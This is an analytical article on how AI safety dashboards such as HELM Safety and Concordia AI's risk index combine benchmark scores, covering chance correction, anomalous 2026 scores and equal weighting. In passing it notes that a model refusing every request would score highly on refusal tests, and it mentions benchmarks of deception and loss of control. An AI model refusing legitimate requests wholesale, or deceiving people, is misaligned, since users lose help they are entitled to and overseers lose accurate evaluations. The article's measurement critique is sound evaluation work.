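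Higher accuracy therefore lowers the miscalibration score, but the data don't show that this has changed any rank, since the order was the same without the miscalibration column. Accuracy is more likely to distort trends over time, because a falling index could partly reflect more accurate models.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model knows the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get one by inventing every answer and stating 0% confidence.

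### HELM Safety in November 2025

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) put the scores from five tests on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and average them. They mention no correction for chance.

One of the tests, BBQ, measures social bias by accuracy. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim both flee from a bombing, and the model must say who planted the bomb. The three options are the two people and "I don't know", so random guessing gets 33%. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page explains that the test asks each question twice, once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. A model that always chose "I don't know" would therefore get about 50%.

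AI judges score the other four tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam mostly reward refusing harmful requests. XSTest also includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so "both excessive caution and unsafe compliance show up" (Stanford AIMS Lab, *XSTest*). A model that refused everything would get full marks on the three refusal tests and average at least 0.60 across all five tests, even if it scored zero on BBQ and XSTest.

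A score of 0.5 can also mean different things on different benchmarks. On BBQ, it means that half the answers were wrong. *SimpleSafetyTests* scores keep the judges' intermediate ratings, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the benchmark, so 0.5 could mean that half the replies were unsafe or that all of them were borderline.

The Future of Life Institute reused the HELM Safety scores of six models, retrieved on 3 November 2025. The table shows each model's average, recalculated from the published columns. The correction for chance uses a chance level of 1/3 for BBQ, and "same range" rescales each column so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1.

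| Model | HarmBench | BBQ | Plain average | With BBQ corrected | Same range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.13 |

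The models rank in the same order in all three versions, and also if the BBQ baseline is 50%. The correction couldn't have changed the order, because the largest BBQ gap between any two models is 0.06, which adds at most 0.006 to the difference between their averages, and the smallest such difference is 0.008, between Gemini and Llama. That difference could be due to chance, since HarmBench has only 321 prompts.

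The ranking mostly follows HarmBench, where the six models' scores differ by up to 0.58, compared with at most 0.08 on the other four tests. Although the average weights all five tests equally, for these models it largely measures resistance to HarmBench's attacks rather than safety more broadly.

### Missing and impossible scores in 2026

The 2026 edition has a more serious problem. On 31 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a BBQ score of 0.00 and Mistral Large had 0.14, both far below the 0.33 that random guessing would get. Luck can't explain either score on a run of 999 questions, the size of the set on the AIMS Lab page.

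The likely cause is formatting. HELM counts a BBQ answer as right only if it matches exactly, so extra words could make a correct answer count as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96 half a year earlier, and its successor is unlikely to have answered every question incorrectly. The same problem may have lowered the scores of Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose predecessors scored 0.94 and 0.97.

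The published averages are also inconsistent about the two lowest scores. Gemini's average of 0.87 must leave out its BBQ score, while Mistral's average of 0.67 must include its BBQ score.

| Model | BBQ | Published average | All five tests | All five, BBQ corrected | Without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
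| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Counting all five tests for every model drops Gemini from a tie for fourth place to seventh. Leaving BBQ out for every model puts Gemini sixth and GLM last. Neither version is ideal, because a score of 0.00 probably doesn't reflect bias, but both compare models on the same tests. When all five tests count for every model, correcting BBQ for chance doesn't change the order.

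Another table in the same edition covers AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro has scores of 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85 in the four risk areas, but the table gives its average as 0.77, which can't be right because no weighted average can be lower than its lowest component.

The TrustLLM benchmark in the same edition may also average numbers on different scales. Its total score is the plain average of six dimensions, based on more than 30 datasets that range from simple classification to open-ended writing. These datasets almost certainly have different chance levels, but the table gives only the six dimension scores, so readers can't correct the individual test scores for chance. The models' totals lie between 0.50 and 0.62, so modest changes in the weights could change how some models rank.

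Experts assign the companies' letter grades by reading the tables together with other evidence, and the Future of Life Institute lets them choose their own weights, so these errors don't affect the grades in any fixed way. HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in one of six areas, and an expert who noticed the 0.00 may have ignored it.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. Its summary for the third quarter of 2025 doesn't state how the platform weights the tests or combines the two scores into the index, so readers can't tell from it whether the index is distorted.

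The cyber tests have different chance levels. WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. CyBench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text, so guessing scores almost nothing.

| Test | Top score a year earlier | Top score in 2025 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
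| WMDP-Cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 | 19.1 | 28% |
| WMDP-Cyber, corrected for chance | 58.5 | 84.0 | 25.5 | 44% |
| CyBench | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 60% |

If the scores were simply averaged, a model that guessed on WMDP-Cyber and failed every CyBench challenge would still get 25 points for cyber knowledge.

Concordia reports growth in percentages, which makes it more important where zero is set. It found that the highest risk index so far had risen over the past year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Subtracting a chance level keeps the gaps between models in the same proportion, but it raises percentage growth because the starting value is smaller. For example, a rise from 60 to 70 is 17%. If guessing alone would score 25, the corrected scores rise from 46.7 to 60, which is 29%. If the chemical index relies more on multiple-choice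 tests than the loss-of-control index does, this effect could explain part of the difference in their growth.

One of Concordia's comparisons doesn't combine capability and safety scores. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" contains every model for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Which models are on the frontier depends only on how they rank on each score, so stretching either scale can't change the result. Changing the weights of the tests within a score still could, because it could change the rankings.

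Readers who compare dashboards also have to check whether higher or lower scores are better. Concordia reports MASK so that higher scores mean more honesty, whereas lower scores are better on the CAIS index.

### Reasons to keep a plain average

Anyone can check a plain average by adding up the columns and dividing. That is why the missing tests for Qwen and Gemini were noticed here. The omissions would have been much harder to find with a more complicated formula.

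They are also stable, whereas stretching each column between its best and worst model makes every score depend on which other models are in the table. In the CAIS data, removing Mistral Large would raise Claude Opus 4.7's rescaled score from 21 to 31 with no change to Claude itself, mainly because the range of the Machiavelli column, which is set by Mistral's high score, would shrink from 14.1 points to 4.6.

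Correcting for chance doesn't have this weakness, because the chance level depends on the test rather than on which models are listed. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard corrected its benchmark scores for chance before averaging them. The method works for multiple-choice questions, but it helps little with refusal rates, calibration errors or deception in games, where the most obvious uninformed strategy may get a perfect score or have no known score.

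Putting numbers on the same range also doesn't make them mean the same thing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases a model passes or fails. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The paper notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

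They recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often each tested situation occurs in real use. Suppose a model fails 10% of cases on each of two tests. If one situation arises in 1,000 of every million conversations and the other in 10, the model would fail about 100 times per million conversations in the first and once in the second. A dashboard that averages the two failure rates gives them equal weight. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can pose risks that differ by a factor of ten once people use them.

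Choosing such weights would require data on real conversations, which are hard to collect without violating users' privacy, and judgments about how bad each failure is. An equal-weight average instead assumes that a point on one test matters as much as a point on any other. CAIS and HELM publish the separate columns, so readers can replace that assumption with their own.
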